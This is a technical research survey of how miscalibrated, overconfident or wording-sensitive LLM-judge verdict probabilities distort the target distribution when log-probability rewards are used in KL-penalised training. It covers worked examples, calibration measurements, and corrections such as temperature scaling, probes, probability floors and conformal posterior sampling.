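Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured verdict probabilities on a fact-checking task. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, received a claim and a set of evidence, wrote its reasoning, and then chose among "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough information". Across 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict it wrote was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 cases the judge chose "supports" or "refutes" although the dataset's label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was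 not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of them. Xu concludes that the verdict token records a decision the judge already made in its reasoning.

Such certainty doesn't show that the judge found the evidence clear. Xu asked two other judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. Among the cases where each had wrongly taken a side, GPT-5.6 Terra said it did in 29 of 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The verdict also depended on where the model ran. Two hosting services running gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt and claims returned different verdicts in 62 of the 279 cases. The likelihood that training uses therefore depends on the host as well as the model, and changing hosts partway through training may change the target.

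In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found a milder version of the same narrowing. Their judges scored responses from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. For GPT-4o, explaining first cut the average standard deviation of the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from 0.103 to 0.039. Explaining first also often made the judgments worse. With the mean of the distribution as the score, Llama-3.1-8B picked the response people preferred 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

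A judge model can't always skip the reasoning. Small judges often relied on it to choose the better of two responses. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark.

### Averaging over reasoning chains

For a judge that reasons first, the probability of "yes" has to include the chance of each line of reasoning. If c is a reasoning chain, then

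p(yes | x, y) = Σ P(c | x, y) p(yes | x, y, c), summed over all chains c.

The judge's probability of "yes", averaged over its chains of reasoning, is the likelihood that the Bayesian result requires. If the final token is nearly certain given each chain, this average is close to the fraction of chains that end in "yes". The reward is the logarithm of this average.

A developer who samples one chain and uses log p(yes | x, y, c) as the reward takes the logarithm before averaging. Suppose half of the chains for B end with a "yes" probability of 0.999 and half with 0.001. The average probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.693. The average of the two logarithms is −3.454, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, and they are equal only if every chain gives the same probability.

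Averaging several chains before taking the logarithm reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The estimated probability is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an overestimate of the same size raises it. Training responds to each output's expected reward, so this bias changes the target. The table assumes that every chain ends with a verdict probability of 0.999 or 0.001, in proportions that give A, B and C their usual averages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with β = 1.

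| Chains per reward | Expected reward for A, B, C | Target for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.22, −3.45, −0.69 | 0.02, 0.16, 0.83 |
| 4 | −4.98, −1.11, −0.12 | 0.02, 0.52, 0.46 |
| 16 | −3.10, −0.73, −0.11 | 0.10, 0.55, 0.34 |
| Exact average | −2.30, −0.69, −0.11 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |

The bias is worst for A, since a small sample of its chains often contains no "yes". With one chain, the target also depends on how extreme the final token's probabilities are. In Xu's first attempt, which asked for one-letter verdicts, the letters the judge didn't choose had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. If chains ending in "no" gave "yes" a log-probability of −24, C would get more than 99.9% of the probability in the one-chain target. An output rejected by one chain in ten would then be penalized far more than it should be.

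Sampling one chain and scoring its verdict 1 or 0 avoids this bias but makes the expected reward p, which leads to the raw-probability target instead.

An unbiased estimate of log p is possible if the number of chains can vary. The developer samples complete chains until one ends in "yes". If n chains ended in "no" before that, the reward is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or 0 if the first chain ended in "yes". The sum includes 1/k only if the first k chains all end in "no", which has probability (1 − p)^k. The expected reward is therefore −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, which is the standard series for log p. Statisticians call this method inverse binomial sampling. It takes 1/p chains on average, which is 2 for B, 10 for A, and 1,000 for an output with a verdict probability of 0.001.

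Rejection sampling needs no such correction, since one chain and one sampled verdict are enough to decide whether to keep an output.

### Generated verdicts, log-probabilities and probes

Xie and colleagues compared ways of reading verdicts from the same small judges, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the judges on two sets of responses, each with a list of criteria. PointRubric covers general instructions, and RaR-Science-Static covers science questions. GPT-4o had labelled every response as meeting or failing each criterion, and the small judges had to reproduce those labels.

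In the generated method, the judge wrote "Yes" or "No", and unreadable replies counted as invalid. The log-probability method used the normalised probability with a cut-off of 0.5. The third method used a probe, a small classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels to predict the verdict from the judge's internal activations. Scores are weighted accuracy for the first set and macro-F1 for the second. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives the "yes" and "no" labels equal weight.

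| Judge size | PointRubric: generated, log-probability, probe | RaR-Science-Static: generated, log-probability, probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.370, 0.582, 0.802 | 0.413, 0.433, 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.518, 0.766, 0.875 | 0.443, 0.449, 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.790, 0.893, 0.913 | 0.496, 0.738, 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.888, 0.907, 0.914 | 0.609, 0.756, 0.864 |

Log-probabilities scored higher than generated verdicts in all eight comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.248. After fine-tuning the judges on GPT-4o's verdicts, this was no longer consistently true. For example, the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 0.902 on PointRubric with generated verdicts and 0.713 with log-probabilities.

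The probe's lead over the log-probability is harder to interpret because the probe learned from labelled examples and the researchers tuned its cut-off on separate data, while the log-probability method used no labels and a fixed cut-off. A judge that ranked responses well but gave "yes" too high a probability would do badly under a fixed cut-off. Gulati and Wunder also found that a reviewer who could check only 5% of the answers would find more errors using probes than using the judge's "yes" probability. But when they applied a probe trained on one mathematics benchmark to the other, with different numerical precision and length limits, the judge's probability ranked answers better in five of six cases.

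Xie and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either the 1.7-billion-parameter probe or the generated verdicts of the 8-billion-parameter judge as the reward. Its score on held-out science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the probe and to 0.594 with the generated verdicts, which took 10.7 times as much judging time. The confidence intervals of the two trained models' scores overlap. GPT-4o provided the labels used to train the probe and also did the final scoring, which may favour the probe.

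The experiment doesn't test the conditioning result, because it didn't use the log-probability judge as a reward, and the probe's reward was a weighted average of probabilities without a logarithm. A developer who did take the logarithm of the probe's output would be conditioning on GPT-4o saying "yes", as estimated by the probe, rather than on the small judge's own verdict.

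## How miscalibrated and overconfident verdicts distort the posterior

A developer who wants to condition on an output being acceptable, and not just on the judge's verdict, needs the judge's probabilities to be accurate. Let g(x, y) be the correct probability, meaning the fraction of outputs like y that are acceptable, and call the target that training would have if the judge reported g the correct target. With β = 1, training on the reported probability p(yes | x, y) aims at

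distorted target = correct target × [p(yes | x, y) / g(x, y)] / R,

where R is the average of the ratio p/g over the correct target, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any other β, the ratio p/g has the exponent 1/β.

### Which errors change the target

In the table below, the correct probabilities for A, B and C are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and β is 1. The last column gives the share of acceptable outputs in each target. The base model's share is 30%.

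| Judge's error | Reported for A, B, C | Target for A, B, C | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 54% |
| Probabilities halved | 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 54% |
| Probabilities squared | 0.01, 0.25, 0.81 | 0.04, 0.46, 0.50 | 69% |
| Log-odds doubled (overconfident) | 0.01, 0.50, 0.99 | 0.03, 0.59, 0.39 | 64% |
| Log-odds halved (underconfident) | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 42% |
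| Odds × 4 (lenient) | 0.31, 0.80, 0.97 | 0.35, 0.46, 0.19 | 43% |
| Odds ÷ 4 (strict) | 0.03, 0.20, 0.69 | 0.11, 0.41, 0.48 | 65% |
| Too high for B only | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.14, 0.64, 0.21 | 53% |

Halving all of the judge's probabilities doesn't change the posterior, but squaring them has the same effect as halving β. A developer who knew about the squaring could undo it by raising β from 1 to 2.

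Doubling the log-odds is only partly like squaring the probability. For A, the reported probability is close to the square of the correct one, but for C, the doubling roughly squares the probability of "no", which barely changes the probability of "yes". Setting β to 2 therefore only approximates the correct target, giving 0.18, 0.56 and 0.26.

Multiplying the odds by 4 moves the target towards the base model because it triples A's reported probability but raises C's by only 8%. The same error would nearly cancel if all the reported probabilities were small, because small probabilities are almost equal to their odds.

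Training with the overconfident or strict judge gives a higher share of acceptable outputs than training with the accurate one, but only because it moves the model further. The overconfident judge's target has a KL divergence from the base model of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the correct target. Training with an accurate judge at β = 0.55 moves the model about as far and gives 67% acceptable outputs, compared with 64% for the overconfident judge.

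A judge's error distorts the target by the ratio of the reported probability to the correct one, whereas most calibration tests measure the difference. Reporting 0.95 instead of 0.90 multiplies an output's weight by 1.06. Reporting 0.06 instead of 0.01 is also an error of 0.05, but it multiplies the weight by 6.

A small β magnifies these ratios. If every reported probability is within 10% of the correct one, each output's probability in the target is off by at most a factor of 1.22 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.1, and about 23,000 at β = 0.02, which is near the bottom of the range in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

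### Overconfident rejections and approvals

A verdict probability of one in a million gives a reward of −13.8, so an overconfident "no" almost removes an answer from the target. If the judge assigned that probability to B, the target would be 40% A and 60% C, with almost no B, even though B supplies half of the base model's acceptable answers. The acceptable share would still rise from 54% to 58%, so a developer who tracked only the pass rate would see an improvement.

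An overconfident "yes" can multiply an output's weight by at most 1/g, because p can't exceed 1. This can still distort the target a lot when the output is common and usually bad. If the judge were certain to accept A, A's share of the target would rise from 20% to 71%, and only 26% of outputs would be acceptable, fewer than in the base model.

When the judge is overconfident in its approvals, the target also barely favours excellent outputs over acceptable ones. If the correct probabilities for two outputs are 0.7 and 0.95, but the judge reports 0.999 and 0.9999, the target raises the odds of the second output over the first by a factor of only 1.0009 relative to the base model, instead of 1.36.

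Coarse scores lose the same information. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored single responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. About two-thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, and conditioning on the scores couldn't favour the better response in those pairs. In a separate test, GPT-5 compared pairs of responses directly. In the 3,662 pairs where its single scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one response, it named a winner 98% of the time, and 78.5% of the winners it named were correct, so it could often tell the responses apart.

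### Measurements of judges' calibration

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), token probabilities and written confidence are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated in one and badly in the other. Landesberg compared the two on 490 pairs of responses. In one condition, the judge answered "A" or "B", and the stated probability came from the probabilities of those tokens. In the other, the judge wrote down the probability that A was better. The observed rate is how often the reference labels favored A.

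| Range of stated probability | Token probability: stated, observed | Written probability: stated, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03, 0.31 | 0.17, 0.12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31, 0.57 | 0.29, 0.41 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50, 0.38 | 0.43, 0.53 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.69, 0.46 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98, 0.61 | 0.88, 0.76 |

The average error over the five ranges is 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for written ones. This average weights every range equally, but most of the token probabilities fell in the top and bottom ranges, so the errors in the middle ranges may be based on few pairs.

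Those two outer ranges matter most for a log-probability reward. With token probabilities, training would favour an output in the top range over one in the bottom range by a factor of 0.98/0.03, or about 33, compared with a factor of 2 based on the observed rates. With written probabilities, the factor would be 5.2, compared with 6.3 based on the observed rates.

Other evidence favours token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites findings that written confidence is often poorly calibrated, and that in models trained with reinforcement learning it is usually less well calibrated than token probabilities. Those findings concern a model's confidence in its own answers and may not hold for judging, so a developer has to test the particular judge and the method used to read its confidence.

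Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 JudgeBench pairs, each with one correct response and one subtly wrong one. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. With self-reported confidence, the error ranged from 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was right 77% of the time, to 74 points for Mistral-Nemo. With normalised token probabilities, it was 45 points for GPT-4o, 65 for Mistral-Nemo and 66 for GPT-4.1-nano.

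The largest of these figures probably overstate the problem. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that some replies were scored as wrong for reasons other than picking the worse response. The token-based measure uses the probability of the chosen option, which is never below 0.5. A judge with a measured accuracy of 20% would therefore have a gap of at least 30 points between its confidence and its accuracy, even if all its probabilities were close to 0.5.

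### From pairs to yes-or-no verdicts

Both comparisons above concern choices between two responses, so they apply most directly if the reward is the log-probability of beating a reference response. For a yes-or-no verdict on one output, they suggest that token probabilities will be too close to 0 or 1. They don't show whether the judge is too lenient, because a judge that is too ready to approve both responses in a pair still has to pick one.

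Pairwise comparisons and yes-or-no verdicts also have different base rates. If the order of each pair is random, the first response is better half the time, whereas acceptable outputs may be 1% of what the base model writes. Yes-or-no verdicts therefore depend much more on the accuracy of small probabilities, where the logarithm is steepest.

There is less evidence on single outputs. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small classifier that decides whether an answer matches a reference. Its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated before any correction and nearly perfectly calibrated after a mild one. A general model with only a prompt may do worse, since this classifier was trained for a well-defined task. Landesberg asked a judge for a 95% confidence interval around its score for each response, and only 74% of the intervals contained the reference score. The judge was therefore overconfident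 on single outputs too, though in written scores rather than verdict probabilities.

### A reward with a spurious component

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) analyses errors that depend on the output. He writes the reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the probability that the output is acceptable, α is between 0 and 1, and s measures a spurious feature that earned approval in the preference data but has no real connection to acceptability. KL-penalised training then multiplies each base probability by exp(αq/λ) × exp((1 − α)s/λ), where λ is the KL coefficient. The second factor distorts the target in the same way as the ratio p/g.

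He illustrates this with an example that has three outputs, though the paper calls it a two-point example. The numbers for α = 0.6 are as follows.

| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward correlates positively with acceptability in samples from the base model, because the first output has a higher reward and is more acceptable than the second, and the third is rare. But the third output has the highest reward, so it gets nearly all the probability as λ approaches zero, and the true acceptance rate falls from 74.3% towards 40%.

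In this example, lowering λ first raises the acceptance rate, to 82% at λ = 0.1 and about 86% at λ = 0.035. The rate then drops to 78% at λ = 0.01 and 55% at λ = 0.005. It is below the base model's rate for any λ under about 0.008. A developer who lowered λ step by step, but checked acceptance only at the first few steps, would see only increases and have no reason to stop.

Even with no spurious component, Gans's reward is q itself rather than log q, so it leads to the raw-probability target instead of a conditioned model. Suppose that the judge reports Gans's reward values as verdict probabilities and the developer takes their logarithms. At β = 1, the third output rises only from 2% to 2.3%, and the acceptance rate rises to 76%. But the logarithm preserves the ranking of outputs, so the third output still dominates as β shrinks, and acceptance falls below the base model's rate when β is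 less than about 0.013.

For very poor outputs, taking the logarithm amplifies the effect of spurious boosts to the verdict probability. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.1 to the verdict probability of an output that should get 0.0001. At β = 1, this increases the output's weight by about 10% if the reward is the raw probability, and about a thousandfold if the reward is the log-probability.

### Rescaling the log-odds

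Temperature scaling divides a judge's log-odds by a number that the developer fits on labelled outputs. For the overconfident judge in the first table, dividing by 2 restores the correct target exactly. Temperature scaling can't correct leniency, because positive log-odds stay positive after division, so the lenient judge's 0.8 for B would remain above 0.5 at any temperature. Platt scaling fits a constant as well as a multiplier, so it can correct both errors.

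Even mild corrections for overconfidence matter. *BERT-as-a-Judge* corrected its judge with a temperature of 1.75. If the judge in the running example were equally overconfident, the uncorrected target would be 5% A, 58% B and 38% C, giving A a quarter of its correct share.

The way a developer trains a judge can build in leniency. Gans gives the formula for weighted cross-entropy, a loss that penalises one kind of mistake more than the other. If w₁ is the weight on acceptable examples and w₀ the weight on unacceptable ones, a judge whose correct probability is q has its lowest loss when it reports

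w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

This multiplies the odds by w₁/w₀, so a weight of 4 to 1 produces the lenient judge in the first table. Gans argues for training the judge to report true probabilities and applying preferences about errors afterwards. His argument assumes that including preferences in the loss makes extra information less valuable to the training process, but some common weightings violate this assumption. He makes an exception for people who find probabilities hard to use, but it hardly applies here because a program computes the reward.

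Recalibration can show that a judge's verdicts carry little information. In Landesberg's data, the observed rate rises only from 0.31 in the lowest range of token probabilities to 0.61 in the highest. Recalibrating would shrink the difference in reward between those ranges from 3.5 to about 0.7, which would keep the target much closer to the base model.

Landesberg also applied isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from scores to labels, to five judges. This improved the overall correlation with the reference labels by about 23% on average but left the quality of the judges' top picks almost unchanged. Such a curve can change a conditioned target even though it can't reverse a ranking.

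Isotonic regression can make a log-probability reward minus infinity. This happens when none of the labelled outputs with the lowest scores is acceptable, because the fitted probability there is then zero. More labels make this less likely, but small probabilities require many of them. A sample of 100 outputs contains no acceptable ones 37% of the time when the correct probability is 0.01, and 90% of the time when it is 0.001.

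Rescaling cannot separate outputs that have the same score. *VERDI* (2026) reports that the token log-probabilities of judges that check claims against evidence are often uninformative. It has the judge check individual claims within a single response and computes a confidence from the results.

### Probes and corrections for groups

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to estimate the probability that a judge's verdict is correct. The judges reason before choosing between two responses. The training data came from about 23,000 response pairs covering human preferences and objectively correct answers. The table gives the expected calibration error of each judge's written confidence, then that of its probe. J1-Llama-8B was fine-tuned for judging, and the other two judges were only prompted.

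| Judge | Correctness pairs from the training collection | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.131, 0.025 | 0.145, 0.077 | 0.045, 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108, 0.028 | 0.107, 0.059 | 0.027, 0.106 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 0.213, 0.069 | 0.263, 0.135 | 0.007, 0.190 |

The probes improved calibration on held-out pairs of the kind they were trained on and on JudgeBench, which was not in their training data. On RewardBench, an easier test, they were underconfident. To use such a probe for yes-or-no verdicts, a developer would set p to the probe's estimate when the verdict is "yes" and to 1 minus the estimate when it is "no". Underconfidence would then pull the target towards the base model. If two outputs should get 0.95 and 0.05 but get 0.8 and 0.2, the target favours the better one by a factor of 4 instead of 19.

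Radharapu and colleagues trained the probes on squared error, which barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. Reporting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.0001 adds only 0.0001 to the expected squared error, compared with about 0.0095 to the expected log loss. The same error changes the log-probability reward by 4.6. Gans also ranks log loss above squared error, but because it gives a learner in his model more incentive to acquire information.

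A judge can be calibrated overall and still favour a type of output. Suppose it gives 0.8 to equal numbers of long and short answers, and 70% of the long ones and 90% of the short ones are acceptable. The judge is right on average, since 80% are acceptable overall. The target should favour short answers by a factor of 1.29 relative to the base model, but it doesn't favour them at all because both types get the same score. At β = 0.1, the factor should be about 12.

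*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats known biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers from the judge's own model family, as miscalibration within groups. Its correction, learned from the judge's scores and a numerical representation of the text, aims to make the probabilities accurate within every group at each level of confidence. The paper proves that this limits a bias if the representation captures the pattern of errors, even when nobody has named the group. Naming the group removes the error that comes from an incomplete representation. Unlike temperature and Platt scaling, this kind of correction can change the order of outputs. The experiments use pairs of outputs, and for single outputs a developer would have to define the groups by the output's own length or origin.

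### Probability floors

A simple protection against vetoes is to replace p with (1 − ε)p + ε for some small ε. The reward then can't fall below log ε, which is −4.6 for ε = 0.01. At β = 1, the new target is a mixture of the original target and the base model, and the base model's share of the mixture is

ε / [(1 − ε)Z + ε],

where Z is the acceptance rate before the change. In the running example Z is 0.3, so a floor of 0.01 mixes in only 3% of the base model.

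The floor is dangerous when acceptable outputs are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of the base model's outputs are acceptable and have a verdict probability of 0.9, while the rest have 0.00001. Without a floor, about 99% of the target consists of acceptable outputs. With a floor of 0.01, about 92% of it consists of bad ones. The floor therefore has to be well below the acceptance rate, which varies from prompt to prompt.

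A floor also restores only part of a wrongly rejected output's share of the target. If the judge gives B a probability of one in a million and the developer sets ε to 0.01, B's share rises from almost nothing to 2%, when it should be 50%. At β = 0.1 the floor has almost no effect, because 0.01 to the tenth power is 10⁻²⁰.

### Posterior sampling tuned to a risk level

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, accept that the scores are unreliable and calibrate the resulting distribution instead. They condition the base model on a score above a threshold, and choose the threshold from labelled outputs:

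1. Draw several answers to each calibration prompt from the base model, and add an abstention such as "I don't know" with a fixed weight of 10%.
2. Ask another model for its confidence in each claim in an answer, and multiply these numbers to get the answer's score. An abstention always scores 1.
3. Label each answer's errors. An abstention counts as having none.
4. For each possible threshold, estimate the average error among the answers that pass, with a margin for the limited data and for stricter thresholds that happen to do worse.
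5. Use the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate within the permitted risk.

The method uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every log-odds or multiplying every odds by 4 would change the threshold but not which answers pass. A poor ranking makes the method abstain more often, but the guarantee on average error still holds.

If every prompt were like the running example, an error-rate limit of 35% would allow B and C, and the target would be 59% B, 20% C and 22% abstentions. A limit of 10% would allow only C, and more than half the responses would be abstentions.

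Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote 20 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o scored the claims and GPT-5.4 labelled them. On the biographies, measured factuality met the target at every level. Compared with a method that deletes doubtful claims from finished answers, theirs gave more complete and helpful responses at strict settings when it did answer. When abstentions were included, GPT-5.4 preferred the biographies edited by deletion. Among the biographies their method did write, the share with no false claims was also slightly lower.

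The guarantee limits the average error rate over prompts, so some prompts can have a much higher error rate than the limit. It holds exactly for choosing among a fixed number of sampled answers, and approximately for sampling from the full conditioned distribution when that number is large. A model trained to imitate that distribution has the guarantee only if it matches the distribution closely.

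### Whose outputs the labels cover

A correction fitted on a benchmark may be wrong for the base model's answers. Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of good and bad answers. If 10% of the base model's answers are good, and good and bad answers otherwise look the same as in the benchmark, a judge calibrated on the benchmark overstates the odds that an answer is good by a factor of 9. The judge is again too lenient, and a single constant can't correct this when the share of good answers differs between prompts.

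*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits a judge's error rate by having it abstain when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold fitted on human labels. The limit assumes that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the later ones. That assumption would fail if a developer fitted the threshold on one model's answers and applied it to another's. Radharapu and colleagues' preference data came from 20 models, while Emmenegger and colleagues drew their calibration answers from the base model.

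The labels also need to compare answers to the same prompt, because only differences between those answers affect the target. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About three-quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where every candidate answer came from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best of four answers 27% of the time, barely better than chance.

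Labels on the base model's own outputs still miss outputs that the base model rarely writes. The third output in Gans's example has a probability of 2%, so a sample of 20 answers will not include it about two times out of three. With a small enough KL coefficient, that output would become nearly the only answer the trained model gives.

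## How the wording of the judge's question changes the posterior

A developer calibrates a judge for one wording of the question. Rewording the question changes the verdict probabilities, and therefore the posterior that training targets. The developer intends some of these changes, but others are errors.

### New events and wording errors

Changing the judge's question from "Is this acceptable?" to "Is this excellent?" changes the event the model is conditioned on. Suppose the judge gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60 of being excellent. The target at β = 1 is then 12% A, 29% B and 59% C, compared with 20%, 50% and 30% for "acceptable". Each posterior is correct for its own question, so the developer has to decide which event to condition on.

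On the credence reading, "Is this acceptable? Yes or No" and "Is this acceptable? No or Yes" refer to the same event, so if they lead to different targets, at least one target is wrong. On the verdict reading, each target is exactly the base model conditioned on a "yes" to that particular prompt, so neither is wrong, however arbitrary the reason they differ.

Many rewordings fall between the two cases. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a language model paraphrase judge prompts. One version asks whether a response is understandable, and another asks whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. The second is arguably stricter, since a reader can understand a response but find it difficult to read. Annotators who compared pairs of these prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that a minor wording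 change, such as removing an instruction to "default to 1.0", can shift a judge's alignment by 1 to 5 percentage points. But a default sets the score for doubtful cases, so removing it may change the event as well as the wording.

A judge can also give the same verdict when new wording changes the event being judged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for 1,000 conversations and kept the responses the same. The judge correctly reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs with responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those with responses from Llama. Stable verdicts alone therefore don't show that a judge is reliable, and a developer who replaces "acceptable" with "excellent" should check that the probabilities change.

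### How training selects wording errors

Suppose the wording of the question adds an error δ(y) to the reward, making it log g(x, y) + δ(y), where g is again the correct probability. The error multiplies each output's weight by exp(δ(y)/β). As with other miscalibration, an error that is the same for every output to a prompt cancels when the weights are normalized. If the error varies between outputs, a smaller β increases its effect.

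Over many outputs, training favours those that the wording happens to flatter. Suppose that δ has a normal distribution over the base model's outputs, with mean zero and variance σ², and is independent of g. The target multiplies the density of δ by exp(δ/β). Completing the square gives

exp(−δ²/2σ²) × exp(δ/β) = constant × exp(−(δ − σ²/β)²/2σ²).

This is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of σ²/β. So a wording whose errors average zero on the base model's outputs overrates the target's outputs by σ²/β on average. The table uses σ = 0.5, so a typical error multiplies or divides the verdict probability by about 1.6.

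| β | Average error in the target | Typical overstatement | Base outputs with an error this large | KL divergence due to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | × 1.3 | 31% | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | × 12 | 1 in 3.5 million | 12.5 |

The last column is drift from the base model that improves nothing.

The second row can't apply to good outputs because the reward can't exceed 0. If an output's correct probability is 0.9, a wording error can add at most 0.105 to its reward. A wording error can overstate the probability by a factor of 12 only if the correct probability is below about 0.08. The formula is therefore a poor guide when nearly all of the base model's outputs are acceptable, and a better one when nearly all are bad.

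The wording of the question often shifts the judge's log-odds. A small shift of ε changes the log-probability by about (1 − p)ε, so the same shift changes A's reward nine times as much as C's. A wording that shifts the log-odds towards "no" by the same amount for every response therefore still changes the posterior.

These errors are easy to miss in a table of probabilities, because shifts in small probabilities look negligible. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, 59% of the items had a probability of "acceptable" below 0.1, so the paper measures effects in log-odds.

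### Experiments that compare verdicts

Subasic and colleagues tested five judge models with five wordings of each prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For yes-or-no questions about whether a reply in a dialogue was interesting, specific, understandable or good overall, the average kappa across wordings ranged from 0.26 to 0.39. Kappa was 0.89 when one prompt was repeated unchanged, and 0.80 for human annotators working from the reworded instructions. Wordings closer in meaning, by a standard similarity measure, didn't produce more consistent verdicts.

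Other experiments found smaller effects, or effects that depended on the model. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 judges' agreement across wordings with their agreement when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the most affected task and 0.057 on the second most affected. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a large Qwen judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations when its output format was changed and it also had to reason first.

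*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models that decide whether to flag content. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of harmless items with the original prompt, 49% after a paraphrase, and 33% after the two answer letters were swapped. Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged 21%, 24% and 16%, respectively.

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such differences are errors rather than changes in the model's judgment. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged their own answers under instructions that differed only in how to express the verdict. The AUROC was 0.617 when "No" meant correct, 0.593 when "False" meant correct, and 0.665 when the question was whether the answer was incorrect. A simple predictor that used the models' internal activations, with the directions related to expression removed, scored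 between 0.78 and 0.80 in the same three conditions, so the activations still contained information that the verdicts expressed poorly.

The low AUROCs also show that the errors varied between answers, because shifting every answer's log-odds by the same amount would not change their ranking. But each question had only one candidate answer, so the errors might vary only from question to question and be the same for all answers to a given question. If so, they would largely cancel in training.

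In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that, for most of the small models they tested, the prompt template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did. Their analysis measures each template's average effect across questions. For a judge, an average effect is less harmful than one that differs between outputs to the same prompt, which is what σ² describes.

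### Experiments that measure probabilities

Counting the verdicts that a rewording reverses is a poor way to measure its effect on training. A rewording that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the verdict but adds only 0.04 to the reward, while one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.40 leaves the verdict at "no" and adds 3.7.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, estimated the probability of each answer from how often models chose it over many separate requests. The experiment covered ten models and twenty moral dilemmas. It varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, and whether "yes" or "no" came first in the list of answers.

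Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning showed the largest effect. With "yes" listed first, the model endorsed an action 91 percentage points less often when "yes" meant endorsing it than when "no" did. Huang attributes 70 points to the word and 21 to its position, which implies a gap of 49 points when "no" came first. Some of this model's replies were unusable, so these figures are less certain than most. With reasoning, the gap shrank by 70 points. In all the models, the effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided.

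*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) found a smaller average effect across eight models and six languages. Reversing the question (from "wrong?" to "right?", for example) moved the probability of the same judgment by 22 points on average, and every combination of model and language was biased towards "no". Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters that stood for full statements removed that bias, but the models then favoured the second statement by 10 points and the statement containing the question's own term by 16.

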